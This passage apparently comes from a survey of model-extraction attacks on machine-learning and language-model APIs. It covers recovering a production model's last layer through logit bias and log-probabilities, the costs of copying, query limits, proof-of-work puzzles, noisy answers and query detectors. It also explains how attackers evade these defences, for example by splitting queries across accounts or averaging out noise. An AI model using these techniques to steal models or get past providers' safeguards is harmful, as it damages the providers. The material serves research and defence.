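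Training on altered pictures, the method behind CloudLeak, also worked less well in the 2023 tests. It raised fidelity to Amazon's emotion model by about five points on FER+ and gave mixed results on RAFDB. At Face++ it lowered fidelity, with copies trained on 2,048 altered FER+ faces reaching 47.51 per cent and those trained on unaltered faces 67.79 per cent. CloudLeak had reported gains of 13 to 22 points at Face++, but it used a different method of altering pictures, a different set of faces and a copy that started from a network trained on faces. Liang and colleagues compare their fidelity at Face++ with a figure of 81 per cent from CloudLeak, but that figure appears to be a different measure, the accuracy of the copy trained on random pictures (58.10 per cent) divided by the accuracy of the service (72.10 per cent).

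MixMatch, which also trains the copy on unlabelled pictures, helped more reliably. It added about one point on Microsoft's service and about six on Amazon's. These gains were far smaller than in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, probably because Liang and colleagues gave the copy only as many unlabelled pictures as labelled ones.

Some of the 2023 comparisons need caution because the basic attack's results varied between experiments. With 2,048 random FER+ faces, it reached 59.66 per cent fidelity to Amazon's model in one experiment and 44.56 per cent in another, presumably because the training settings differed. That 15-point gap is larger than most of the gains and losses under study, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments.

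### The last layer of a language model

Commercial language models are far too large for the attacks that recover small networks exactly. The models also take text as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead worked backwards from the output and recovered one layer of models that OpenAI was selling.

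A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. For a given prompt p, its earlier layers produce a list of h numbers, g(p), where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, and produces a raw score, or logit, for every token. The model then turns the logits into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(W · g(p))

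A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its width, h. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, for example, while the open LLaMA models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The list of logits, one for each token, therefore contains only h independent numbers.

Take a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) in W. Three prompts give these results:

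| Prompt | g(p) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 3) |

An attacker sees only the last column, where row C equals row B minus row A. Every further prompt would also give some combination of the first two rows, so the attacker can infer that the width is 2. For a real model, the attacker collects logits for more than h random prompts and computes the singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that counts the independent directions in a table of numbers. Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the singular values.

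The same calculation gives the last layer, except that the result is W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. No attacker can remove that ambiguity completely, because earlier layers could compensate for the multiplication and leave every answer the same. For five of six open models, the method found the width to within one. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768, and Carlini and colleagues showed that this model uses only 757 directions.

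Commercial services did not return logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of as many as 300 tokens, to ban or encourage particular words. An attacker can combine these features by adding the same large bias to five chosen tokens, which pushes them into the top five. As in any softmax model, the differences between their log probabilities equal the differences between their logits. If one of the five is always the same reference token, each query yields the logits of four new tokens relative to it. Finding a width of 1,024 this way takes slightly more than 1,024 prompts and about as many tokens for each prompt, or roughly 260,000 queries at four tokens per query.

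With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two of its models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The recovered layers showed that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but did not extract its last layer. OpenAI helped confirm the results, and the researchers then deleted the data.

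As in equation solving, random prompts are enough for this attack, but it needs detailed output. The recovered layer is a small part of the model and isn't enough to run a copy of it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that attackers have not reached the next layer down because the answers don't reveal enough, and that no new technique would change this.

### What providers changed and newer attacks

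Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that major providers have removed or restricted the bias feature. However, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI service that still accepted a bias and returned the log probability of the most likely token.

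With that much access, an attacker can still work out any token's probability. The smallest bias that makes the model pick the token equals the gap between that token and the most likely one. A binary search over biases from 0 to 100 finds this gap to within 0.0001 in 20 queries. Under the earlier arrangement, one query was enough for four tokens, so the attack now takes about 80 times as many queries.

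By 2026, whether customers received token probabilities depended on the provider and the model. According to the documentation that *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) cites, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's models returned none, while Google's Gemini and OpenAI's older chat interface returned them for the 20 most likely tokens.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) showed that 20 log-probabilities from a single call can reveal which number format a model uses for its logits. Formats differ in precision, and a coarse format can represent only certain values. Turning logits into log-probabilities shifts all of them by the same amount, so the researchers searched for a shift that would put all 20 back on values that a given format can represent. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a coarser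 16-bit one, and that Google's Gemini 2.0 used 32 bits. The format is a minor secret, but the provider had not meant to reveal it, and because the attack needs only one call, there is no sequence of queries for a provider to detect.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* presents a way to infer a model's depth, width and number of parameters without the bias feature. The method still relies on probabilities, so it would not work on a service that returns only text.

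## What an attack costs, and how prices and query limits change it

Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the last layers of two OpenAI models. An attacker pays a fee for each query and may have to wait if the service limits how many it answers in a day. Training a copy also takes unlabelled inputs, computing and working time. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on what the attacker gains, which may be avoiding future fees, saving the cost of labelling data and developing a model, or getting a message past a filter.

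### The break-even point

Suppose a service charges p per prediction and someone needs m predictions. Buying them costs m × p. Copying the model costs q × p for the q queries, plus a fixed sum F for data, computing and labour, plus h for every prediction the copy later makes on the attacker's own machines. The two costs are equal when

m = (q × p + F) ÷ (p − h)

If F and h are negligible, the price cancels out and m equals q, so copying saves money once the attacker needs more predictions than the attack takes queries. Tramèr and colleagues apply this rule to the loan tree they copied at BigML with 1,150 queries. Anyone who wants more than that many predictions has a financial reason to copy the tree. At BigML's lowest rates in 2016, the queries would have cost between about 12 cents and $5.75, depending on the customer's subscription.

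Raising the fee does not protect the owner, because it raises the cost of honest use by the same proportion as the cost of the attack's queries. If copying also has fixed costs, a higher fee makes it more attractive. When F is $100 and h is zero, the break-even point for the BigML tree falls from 101,150 predictions at a tenth of a cent each to 11,150 at one cent each.

The formula also assumes that the answers to the attack's queries have no other use. This holds for the BigML attack, which sent made-up applicants with blank fields. An attacker who sends real photographs they needed to label anyway gets those labels as well as a copy of the model, so the attack costs less than the formula gives.

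For larger models, the break-even point can be more queries than most customers need. Tramèr and colleagues sent 108,200 queries to each of their small neural networks. They thought that more queries might improve the copies but doubted that the attacker would then save money compared with honest use.

### Published attacks at one price and one limit

The table below shows what attacks from the earlier sections would cost at Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, and how long they would take under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, like DatumBox's. The query count in the last row is a round number. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) puts data-free attacks at 2 million to 20 million queries.

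| Target and answers | Queries | Fees | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with 64 features, labels only | 900 | $0.09 | 1 day |
| Amazon's census model, with scores | 1,485 | $0.15 | 2 days |
| Linear classifier with 64 features, 40% of labels wrong | 36,546 | $3.65 | 37 days |
| Small neural networks, labels only | 108,200 | $10.82 | 109 days |
| Deep image classifier, attacker has no images | 10 million | $1,000 | 27 years |

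The fees in the first four rows would hardly deter anyone. Returning wrong labels 40 per cent of the time makes the attack on the linear classifier 40 times as expensive, but the attack still costs less than $4. The daily limit has more effect, though it rules out only the data-free attack. An attacker willing to wait can carry out the others.

The provider may also replace the model while the attacker waits. Amazon's sentiment classifier changed its label on about 17 per cent of film reviews between 2020 and 2021. A copy trained on answers collected over 109 days could mix two versions of the target, and one trained on answers collected over 27 years would be useless.

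Most dollar figures in this literature are query counts multiplied by a list price. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked models on their own server and calculated the fees from Amazon's price. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), a study of attacks on language classifiers, did much the same with Google's prices. Google sold no service for two of the tasks, so the study used the prices of Google's entity and sentiment analysis services instead. Such estimates leave out the attacker's labour and computing. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to tell whether an attack costs less than building the target model.

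### Current prices and quotas

Ready-made image classifiers now cost more per query than Amazon's 2016 predictions did. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $1 per thousand images for the first million images in a month. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists the first 1,000 images each month as free and the next ones at $1.50 per thousand. Oracle charges $0.25 per thousand in its worked example. The next table applies these rates to the same query counts. It leaves out Amazon's free allowances and assumes the attacker sends every query within one month.

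| Queries | Amazon | Google | Oracle | Time at Google's quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $0.90 | Free | $0.23 | 30 seconds |
| 36,546 | $36.55 | $53.32 | $9.14 | 20 minutes |
| 108,200 | $108.20 | $160.80 | $27.05 | 1 hour |
| 10 million | $7,200 | $12,498.50 | $2,500 | 3.9 days |

Only the last row would strain an individual's budget. A new Amazon customer can get up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 images, which would cover any of the first three rows.

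Volume discounts also make large attacks cheaper. Amazon's price for labelling falls from $0.001 to $0.00025 per image once a customer passes 35 million images in a month, and Google's price falls by a third after 5 million. These discounts make sense for honest customers, but they lower the price of each extra query as a customer's total becomes more suspicious.

Google Cloud's quotas are high enough that they do little against extraction. Each project can run label detection on 1,800 images a minute, or about 2.6 million a day, and Google lists no daily limit for that feature. On Vertex AI, the platform where customers run their own models, Google has allowed 30,000 online prediction requests a minute in each region, enough to make 10 million requests in under six hours. Google says the quotas exist to share resources fairly and smooth out spikes in demand. Customers can set lower quotas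 for individual users, including users to whom they resell predictions.

### When copying does not pay

An attacker who only wants a working classifier can often get one for less by paying to have data labelled and training a model on it. Shafran and colleagues compare the two costs for CIFAR-10's 60,000 photographs. They treat the photographs as free, since anyone can collect them from the internet, and put the price of labelling them at $2,000 with Google's labelling service or $2,400 with Amazon's. A data-free attack with 20 million queries therefore saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Amazon's 2016 price was just below that, but at its current price for images, the queries would cost $13,200, more than five times as much as the labels.

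They also calculate that an attacker who queries only 3,000 suitable photographs breaks even at 80 cents per query. This makes the attack look better than it is, because it compares a copy trained on 3,000 photographs with a much more accurate model trained on 60,000. In their own tests, true labels were about as useful as the target's answers, so the attacker could instead pay people to label the same 3,000 photographs. That would cost $120 at Amazon's four cents each, while querying an image service would cost $3. The attack therefore saves $117, which is less than a day's pay for most people who could carry it out.

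Labelling is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) estimates what a thief would save by taking a finished face-recognition model from a mobile app:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Labelling 750,000 images | $9,000 |
| Five engineers for a year | $725,000 |
| A year of storage and training | $38,040 |
| Total | $772,040 |

Stealing the model file saves an attacker the whole cost of developing the model, while an attacker who steals only its answers still has to train a model on them. At a tenth of a cent per image, querying a service with all 750,000 images would cost $750 and save $8,250 in labelling, about 1 per cent of the development cost. The answers may also spare the engineers some work, but probably not most of it.

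Running the copy also costs money. Amazon charges $4 an hour to host a custom image classifier, and in one of its examples such a model handles about 10,000 images an hour. That is $0.0004 per image, against $0.001 for the ready-made service. Amazon charges $1 an hour for training, and nine out of ten custom models cost $24 or less to train. If an attacker spends $24 on training and $10 on 10,000 queries, the formula above gives a break-even point of about 57,000 images, leaving out the attacker's time and assuming the machine is always busy. A business that keeps the model running all day to classify a few hundred images pays $96 a day, while the ready-made service would charge less than a dollar. Attackers with their own hardware can run the copy for less, but copying never saves fees when the service is priced below the cost of running the copy.

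Free models and data further weaken the case for copying a model. In a test by Jagielski and colleagues, even a copy of a classifier trained on a billion images barely beat a model trained on public labels. Copying makes more sense when labels are expensive, such as those only a specialist doctor can supply. But medical images are also hard to get, and an attacker without them has little to send to the service.

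*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) counts queries and distinct inputs as separate budgets for an attacker targeting a language model. Good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers, so an attacker may run out of prompts before running out of money. An attacker with queries to spare can resend a prompt and get a different answer, whereas repeating an input to a classifier that always gives the same label reveals nothing new. An attacker with more prompts than queries has to choose which prompts to send, which is the problem active learning was designed for.

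These calculations do not apply to an attacker who copies a fraud detector to get past it. Even the $12,498.50 in the table could be a reasonable investment for that purpose.

### What a query limit stops

*I Stolenly Swear* distinguishes the number of queries an attack needs, which depends on the method, from the query budget, which outside conditions impose. An attack works fully only if the budget covers the queries it needs. The paper cites a survey of deployed models in which outsiders could not query most models at all, and the budget could be under 100 or under 1,000 queries. It also finds that data-free attacks need, on average, more than 100 queries for every example in the target's training set, or over 6 million for a model trained on 60,000 images.

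The effect of a query limit depends on the period it covers. A limit per minute, like Google's, only spreads the queries out. A daily limit makes an attack take longer but does not cap its total queries. A lifetime limit on each account caps the total, so a limit of 5,000 queries would stop the 36,546-query attack on a noisy linear classifier but not the 900-query attack on the same classifier without noise.

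A query limit can also protect training data if the service returns only labels. At 1,000 queries a day, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' label-only membership test would need 250 days to test 100 records. An attacker who sees scores could test all 100 on the first day.

Active learning weakens query limits most when the model is simple. Formulas from learning theory imply that, at 1,000 queries a day, an attacker would need 21 months to copy a linear classifier with 64 features to within an error of 0.01 per cent using random queries, but less than a day using well-chosen ones. For deep image classifiers, the best savings in laboratory tests would shorten a 30-day attack only to 20 days, and active learning saved nothing on live services that returned scores. A provider can therefore base its limit on the number of random queries an attacker needs if its model is deep, but not if it is linear.

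DatumBox is in between. Shi and colleagues designed their active-learning attack for services with strict query limits, and they warned that a service might block users who call it too often. But five days of random queries gave them a better copy than the active-learning attack did.

Query limits are also less effective when one person controls several accounts. Google's quotas, for example, apply to each project separately. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, 37 accounts can finish the 37-day attack in one day. To prevent this, the provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, which is easier when customers sign contracts than when anyone can register for free. Libon and colleagues include the attacker's ability to get round quotas and monitoring among the factors that determine the query budget. A limit on a model's total queries across all users would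 remove the advantage of extra accounts, but one heavy user could then use it up for everyone.

A strict query limit can make a service unworkable for honest customers. In one of Oracle's pricing examples, a customer classifies a million images and then adds 100,000 a month. Under a limit of 1,000 images a day, the first million would take almost three years, and the customer would never catch up because more than 3,000 new images would arrive each day. Amazon's examples include a customer who labels 2.5 million images a month, or about 83,000 a day. A limit high enough for that customer would let an attacker send 108,200 queries in two days. Providers cannot tell the two apart by query volume alone, so they also look at what customers send, which the next section covers.

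### Making suspicious customers pay more

A provider could charge suspicious customers more instead of cutting them off. Like ordinary fees, however, higher prices barely affect small attacks. Multiplying Amazon's 2016 price by 100 would raise the cost of the 900-query attack from 9 cents to $9, and the cost of the 108,200-query attack to $1,082.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested a version in which customers pay with computing time. The server holds back each answer until the customer's computer has solved a puzzle, and the puzzles get harder for customers whose queries reveal more than expected:

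1. Before offering the service, the provider trains many models, 250 in the tests on digits and house numbers and 50 in the tests on CIFAR-10, on separate parts of its data.
2. For each query, these models vote on the label. If nearly all agree, the answer reveals little about the training data. If they split, it reveals more, and the server records a higher privacy cost, a measure taken from differential privacy.
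3. The server adds up each customer's privacy costs and compares the total with what it would expect from an honest customer who had sent as many queries.
4. The difficulty of the next puzzle grows exponentially with the gap between the two.
5. The customer's computer solves the puzzle, the server checks the solution, and the customer gets the unaltered answer.

The puzzle is a version of HashCash, the scheme behind Bitcoin mining. It uses a hash function, which scrambles text into a number. The server sends a string, and the customer's computer has to find an ending for it that makes the hash of the full string start with k zeros in binary. There is no known shortcut to trying one ending after another, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server needs only one calculation to check the solution.

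On CIFAR-10, the puzzles had these effects:

| Who is querying | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 65.7% |
| MixMatch, suitable images | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Knockoff Nets, unrelated images | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Knockoff Nets, unrelated images | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |
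| Data-free attack | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The first row shows how accurate a copy would be if an honest customer trained one on the answers. The puzzles made Knockoff Nets more than 160 times slower but hardly affected MixMatch, which built the best copy. MixMatch's queries came from the same kind of images as the target's training data, so the server could not tell them from an honest customer's. The defence therefore works only against attackers who lack such images.

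Even the large slowdowns add little to the attacker's bill. *Mind Your Weight(s)* lists an Amazon machine with a graphics chip, more hardware than the puzzles need, at $4.284 an hour. At that price, a day of puzzles for the larger Knockoff attack costs about $100, and the extra 30 days for the data-free attack cost about $3,100. An attacker can also shorten the wait by splitting the puzzles among several machines.

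The exponential scale may also slow down honest customers. On CIFAR-10, the smaller Knockoff attack had a total privacy cost only 18 per cent higher than the honest customer's, yet it took 131 times as long. A customer whose photographs come from an unusual camera, or show objects that the target rarely saw in training, might face a similar delay. Dziedzic and colleagues tested only an honest customer whose images resembled the training data. They suggest that a provider whose customers vary a lot could set a range of normal privacy costs instead of a single figure.

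The puzzles work against active learning because the inputs a copy is least certain about tend to be those on which the provider's models disagree. Dziedzic and colleagues tested an attacker who instead sent the inputs that looked most certain, which reduced the privacy cost but in most cases produced a worse copy. Adding active learning to MixMatch, the strongest attack, made almost no difference to the copy's accuracy.

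Splitting an attack across accounts is a more serious problem, because the server totals privacy cost separately for each account. Dziedzic and colleagues propose basing each puzzle's difficulty on the privacy cost of that query alone, so that an attacker would do the same amount of work with one account or fifty. They left building and testing this version to future work. It would still set easy puzzles for queries that look ordinary, which are the kind MixMatch attacks use.

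## Experiments with defences that alter answers or detect attackers

Unlike computing puzzles, which leave a service's answers unchanged, some defences alter the answers so that an attacker learns less from them. Others check the queries for signs of an attack.

### Rounding the scores

The simplest change is to return scores with fewer decimals. An attacker can recover the logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and a constant of 0.5 from three exact scores. If the service rounds those scores to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the same calculation gives weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. All three numbers are about 2 per cent too small in magnitude, so the copy's scores are slightly less extreme than the original's. The boundary depends only on the ratios between the numbers, which hardly change, so the two models give the same label to almost every input.

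Rounding distorts the attacker's estimate of the weighted sum more when scores are near 0 or 1. An input scored 0.994 has a weighted sum of 5.1, but an attacker who sees 0.99 calculates 4.6. A score of 0.996 becomes 1.00, which gives no usable equation. An attacker who chooses the queries can keep to inputs that score near 0.5, where rounding to two decimals shifts the weighted sum by at most 0.02. The attacker can also search for the input at which the rounded answer changes from 0.62 to 0.63, because the true score there is 0.625. In the example, about ten queries along one feature give an equation roughly ten times as precise as a single rounded score. Adaptive queries are therefore useful against this kind of model when scores are rounded, although they are unnecessary when scores are exact.

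Tramèr and colleagues repeated their equation-solving attacks on softmax models with the scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect, and BigML already returned only five. Rounding to two or three made the copied models worse, but they were still far better than copies trained on labels alone.

Rounding protected some decision trees much better, because path finding uses the score to recognise a leaf and rounding makes more leaves look alike. On most of the classification trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. But rounding did not protect the tree that predicted a taxpayer's state, or another that rated the importance of emails, until the scores had only two decimals. The state tree has 318 leaves and some fifty labels, so only about six leaves share each label, and three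 decimals are usually enough to tell them apart. Rounding scores does not protect regression trees, because the predicted number already identifies the leaf.

Google's emotion classifier replaces each score with one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Liang and colleagues imitated this on answers from Amazon and Face++ by dividing the scores into intervals and replacing each score with the midpoint of its interval, so that anything from 0.5 to 0.7 became 0.6. The copies' fidelity to Amazon's model fell on all four sets of faces, by 0.45 to 2.76 points and by 1.68 on average. For Face++, it fell on two sets and rose on the other two, for an average loss of 0.25 points. One would expect a small effect, because the copies learned from thousands of pictures and rounding usually leaves the most likely label unchanged.

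None of these tests measured what honest customers lose. Customers who need only a label lose nothing. But a fraud team that can check only 500 of a day's 100,000 transactions needs to rank them. If scores are rounded to two decimals, transactions scored 0.0049 and 0.0001 both come back as 0.00, although the first has 49 times the estimated probability of fraud. This rounding would hamper that team more than it would hamper someone copying a logistic regression.

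### Flipping labels at random

A provider that returns only labels can make some of them wrong. If it flips each label with a fixed probability ρ below one half, an attacker can outvote the errors by repeating queries, as Proposition 1 shows. Learners built for noisy labels do better. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite methods for halfspaces whose number of queries grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The table applies that formula to a two-label model that is right 95 per cent of the time:

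| Labels flipped | Accuracy customers see | Attacker's queries, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 86% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 77% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 59% | 25 times |

Flipping answers at rates that customers might tolerate barely hinders the attacker. Even at a flip rate of 40 per cent, which makes the service close to useless, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered the halfspace with 64 features, using 36,546 queries, about 40 times as many as without noise. Their method splits the problem into 63 smaller ones, solves each with a search that allows for wrong answers, and combines the results. It requires knowing the flip rate in advance, but an attacker can estimate that by sending one input many times and counting the answers.

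The provider can prevent both that estimate and the outvoting by always returning the same answer to the same input. An attacker could then query several inputs very close together. Away from the boundary, these inputs have the same true label, but the server flips each one's label independently.

### Noise near the boundary

A provider could also give wrong answers only for the inputs that an active learner wants most. Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed such a defence in 2014, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe and test it. The owner trains a normal distribution of halfspaces rather than one halfspace, chosen so that any halfspace drawn from it classifies accurately. For every query, the server draws a new halfspace and returns its label.

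If the boundaries of the drawn halfspaces tilt around the average one with a standard deviation of five degrees, an input ten degrees from the average boundary gets a wrong label about 2 per cent of the time. The rate rises to 42 per cent at one degree and 49 per cent at a tenth of a degree. Honest customers notice little because most of their inputs lie well away from the boundary. An active learner closes in on the boundary, so it sends nearly all its queries where the labels are least reliable.

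In the 2014 tests, on 15 public data sets, answering each query with a halfspace drawn at random from a distribution typically made the geometric error of active learners' copies about ten times as large as a fixed model did, with or without ordinary noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that their own query-synthesis methods also failed against this defence. They had 1,000 halfspaces from the distribution label each input that one method had generated, and the labels disagreed with the target about half the time. On some inputs the disagreement rate was slightly above half, so a majority vote would give the wrong label, and the attacker can't tell which inputs those are.

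A much simpler attack then succeeded. The attacker draws random inputs of length one in every direction, asks for their labels, adds up the inputs labelled "yes" and subtracts those labelled "no". The direction of the total estimates the weights. If the true weights are (1, 0), the input (0.8, 0.6) gets "yes" and (−0.8, 0.6) gets "no", so the total is (1.6, 0). The parts along the weights add up and the sideways parts cancel. An input next to the boundary, such as (0.02, 1.00), moves the total by only 0.02 along the weights whichever label it gets, and the sideways parts of such inputs cancel over many queries, so random answers there do little harm. Inputs far from the boundary, which the server labels correctly, contribute most to the estimate.

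This is passive learning, and it needs far more queries than the active attack it replaces. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed at most about 10,000 queries for a geometric error of 0.1 and about 10 million for 0.001. At Amazon's 2016 price, those queries would cost $1 and $1,000. A query limit could stop the second attack but could hardly stop the first. With an error of 0.1, the copied model disagrees with the original on about 3 per cent of inputs if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions.

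Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch" for defenders, and that preventing extraction may require a provider to sacrifice accuracy. A useful service has to answer most ordinary inputs correctly, and an attacker can use those answers for passive learning. Noise near the boundary can remove the advantage of choosing queries, which is large for halfspaces. To defeat passive learning too, the provider would have to return wrong answers on the ordinary inputs that customers pay to have answered. They present this as a lesson from their experiments and leave a full investigation to later work.

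### Scores that mislead the copy

With deep networks, defenders have concentrated on the scores. Suppose a picture's true scores are 0.55 for "cat", 0.40 for "lynx" and 0.05 for "truck". A service that returns 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 still gives the right label, but a copy trained on these scores learns that the animal looks somewhat like a truck. Orekondy and colleagues, who had developed Knockoff Nets, proposed a more systematic version in 2019. Each training step adjusts the copy to match the scores it receives, and their defence alters the scores to send these adjustments as far as possible in the wrong direction. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi proposed in 2020 to give wrong answers only to inputs unlike the training data.

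If a defence alters the confidence scores but never changes the top label, an attacker can ignore the scores and train on the labels. Such a defence therefore can't leave the attacker worse off than a service that returns only labels. Losing the scores lowered fidelity by about 13 points in the CIFAR-10 test by Pal and colleagues, where the attacker used unrelated pictures, but it made almost no difference in experiments by Shafran and colleagues where the attacker's pictures resembled the training data. Defences that answer wrongly on unusual inputs also fail to stop an attacker with pictures like the training data, and they give wrong labels to honest customers whose data look unusual.

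Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, describe a defence that also changes labels, but only for accounts that a detector has flagged. The server adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to each label's logit, or raw score. If one of two labels leads by g, the other overtakes it with probability Φ(−g/(√2σ)), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With σ = 2, the second label overtakes a lead of 3.5 about 11 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 43 per cent of the time, so the defence, like the 2014 one, affects uncertain inputs most.

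The same σ harms some models far more than others, because some produce much larger logits. Wang and colleagues therefore measure σ relative to the median lead of the top label on a validation set. With that adjustment, accuracy fell along a similar curve for every model they tried, so a provider can use this curve to choose the noise for a target accuracy. Across 25 combinations of image model and data set, the resulting accuracy was within 1.1 per cent of the target on average.

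They then let attackers train copies on the noisy scores. The picture service was a CIFAR-100 classifier, which the attacker queried with 25,000 new pictures. The language service answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the attacker sent 12,042 of them. The columns show accuracy when the noise leaves the service with all, 95, 85 or 75 per cent of its normal accuracy:

| Model | No noise | 95% | 85% | 75% |
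|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture service | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| Copy, smaller network | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| Copy, same network as the service | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Copy, different type of network | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |
| Language service | 72.0% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Copy, small (44.1% before the attack) | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Copy, medium (59.0% before) | 62.1% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
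| Copy, large (64.2% before) | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |

At the strongest setting, querying the language service gave the two larger copies no benefit. On pictures, however, all three copies were more accurate than the degraded service whose answers they were trained on, because training on thousands of noisy answers averages out part of the noise. The service lost 16.8 points of accuracy and the copies lost about ten, so a customer whom the detector flags by mistake loses more than a thief does. That customer would see the service's label change on 42.6 per cent of inputs.

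The attacker can also average out the noise on purpose by sending each picture several times. Wang and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the error in one input's logits faster than averaging, which divides the variance of the noise by the number of repeats. Sending each picture twice raised the copy's accuracy from 50.0 to 54.3 per cent. Four queries per picture raised it to 56.9 per cent and 16 raised it to 60.4, almost the 60.5 per cent reached by copying an undefended service. At Amazon's current price, sending 25,000 pictures 16 times each costs $400, compared with $25 for sending them once.

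The server can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by fixing the noise for each input. With that change, 16 repeats left the copy at 50.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues accept that an attacker could instead send slightly altered versions of each picture, each of which gets its own noise, and average the answers. They did not run an active-learning attack, but they expect one to do badly because their noise changed the labels of the least certain fifth of the CIFAR-100 pictures 72.8 per cent of the time.

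Everything in this scheme depends on the detector. An attacker whom it misses receives clean answers.

### Spotting unnatural queries

Many attacks produce queries that no honest customer would send. A line search sends inputs along one straight line, halving the step each time, and an attack that alters pictures sends long runs of nearly identical images. PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, monitors the distribution of consecutive queries and raises an alarm when that distribution departs from normal use. Active attackers therefore face a trade-off, because the queries that most reduce the number they need are also the easiest to recognise.

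Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested PRADA and two newer detectors, SEAT and MMD, on queries to language models. SEAT compares pairs of queries for similarity, while MMD measures how far a whole batch of queries lies from normal traffic. A public model first turned each query into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers set the alarm thresholds using 16 batches of 50 honest queries, then tried the detectors on four more honest batches and 20 batches from each of two attacks.

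The first attack, SeqKD, takes its queries from a fixed collection, four-fifths of which are prompts that real people typed to chatbots. The second, QEDKS, starts from three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups:

| Attack | Detector | Attack batches flagged, of 20 | Honest batches flagged, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | MMD | 0 | 0 |
| SeqKD | PRADA | 1 | 1 |
| SeqKD | SEAT | 1 | 0 |
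| QEDKS | MMD | 20 | 0 |
| QEDKS | PRADA | 0 | 1 |
| QEDKS | SEAT | 20 | 0 |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch of generated queries and almost none of the natural ones. PRADA caught almost nothing, though it was not designed for text and may do better on images. Four honest batches are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would still flag none of the four about one time in 16, and a provider with a million customers needs a false-alarm rate far below 1 per cent.

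An attacker can largely avoid such detectors by sending real inputs picked at random. The attacker need not lose much by this, since active learning gained less than a point at best on the live services that Liang and colleagues tested. The attacker can also divide the queries among many accounts so that no single account looks odd. Detection therefore works best against attackers who have no realistic data and must invent their inputs, and against attacks on simple models, where well-chosen queries save the most.

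### Linking the answers of different accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* presents LADS, a defence meant for attackers who use many accounts. Language models and image generators use random numbers to produce each answer, and the service normally draws new ones every time. Under LADS, the service sorts queries into groups by meaning and computes the random numbers from the group and how many queries the account has already sent in that group.

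A customer who asks ten questions about fractions gets ten independent answers, each with the same probabilities as before. But every account's third fractions question uses the same random numbers, so two accounts get the same answer if their third questions are identical. In the simplest version, where the random numbers don't depend on the query, 50 accounts sending 20,000 queries each collect 20,000 different answers instead of a million. According to bounds from learning theory, the gap between a copy's performance in training and on new data is about one over the square root of the number of independent examples, so the gap would be about seven times as large.

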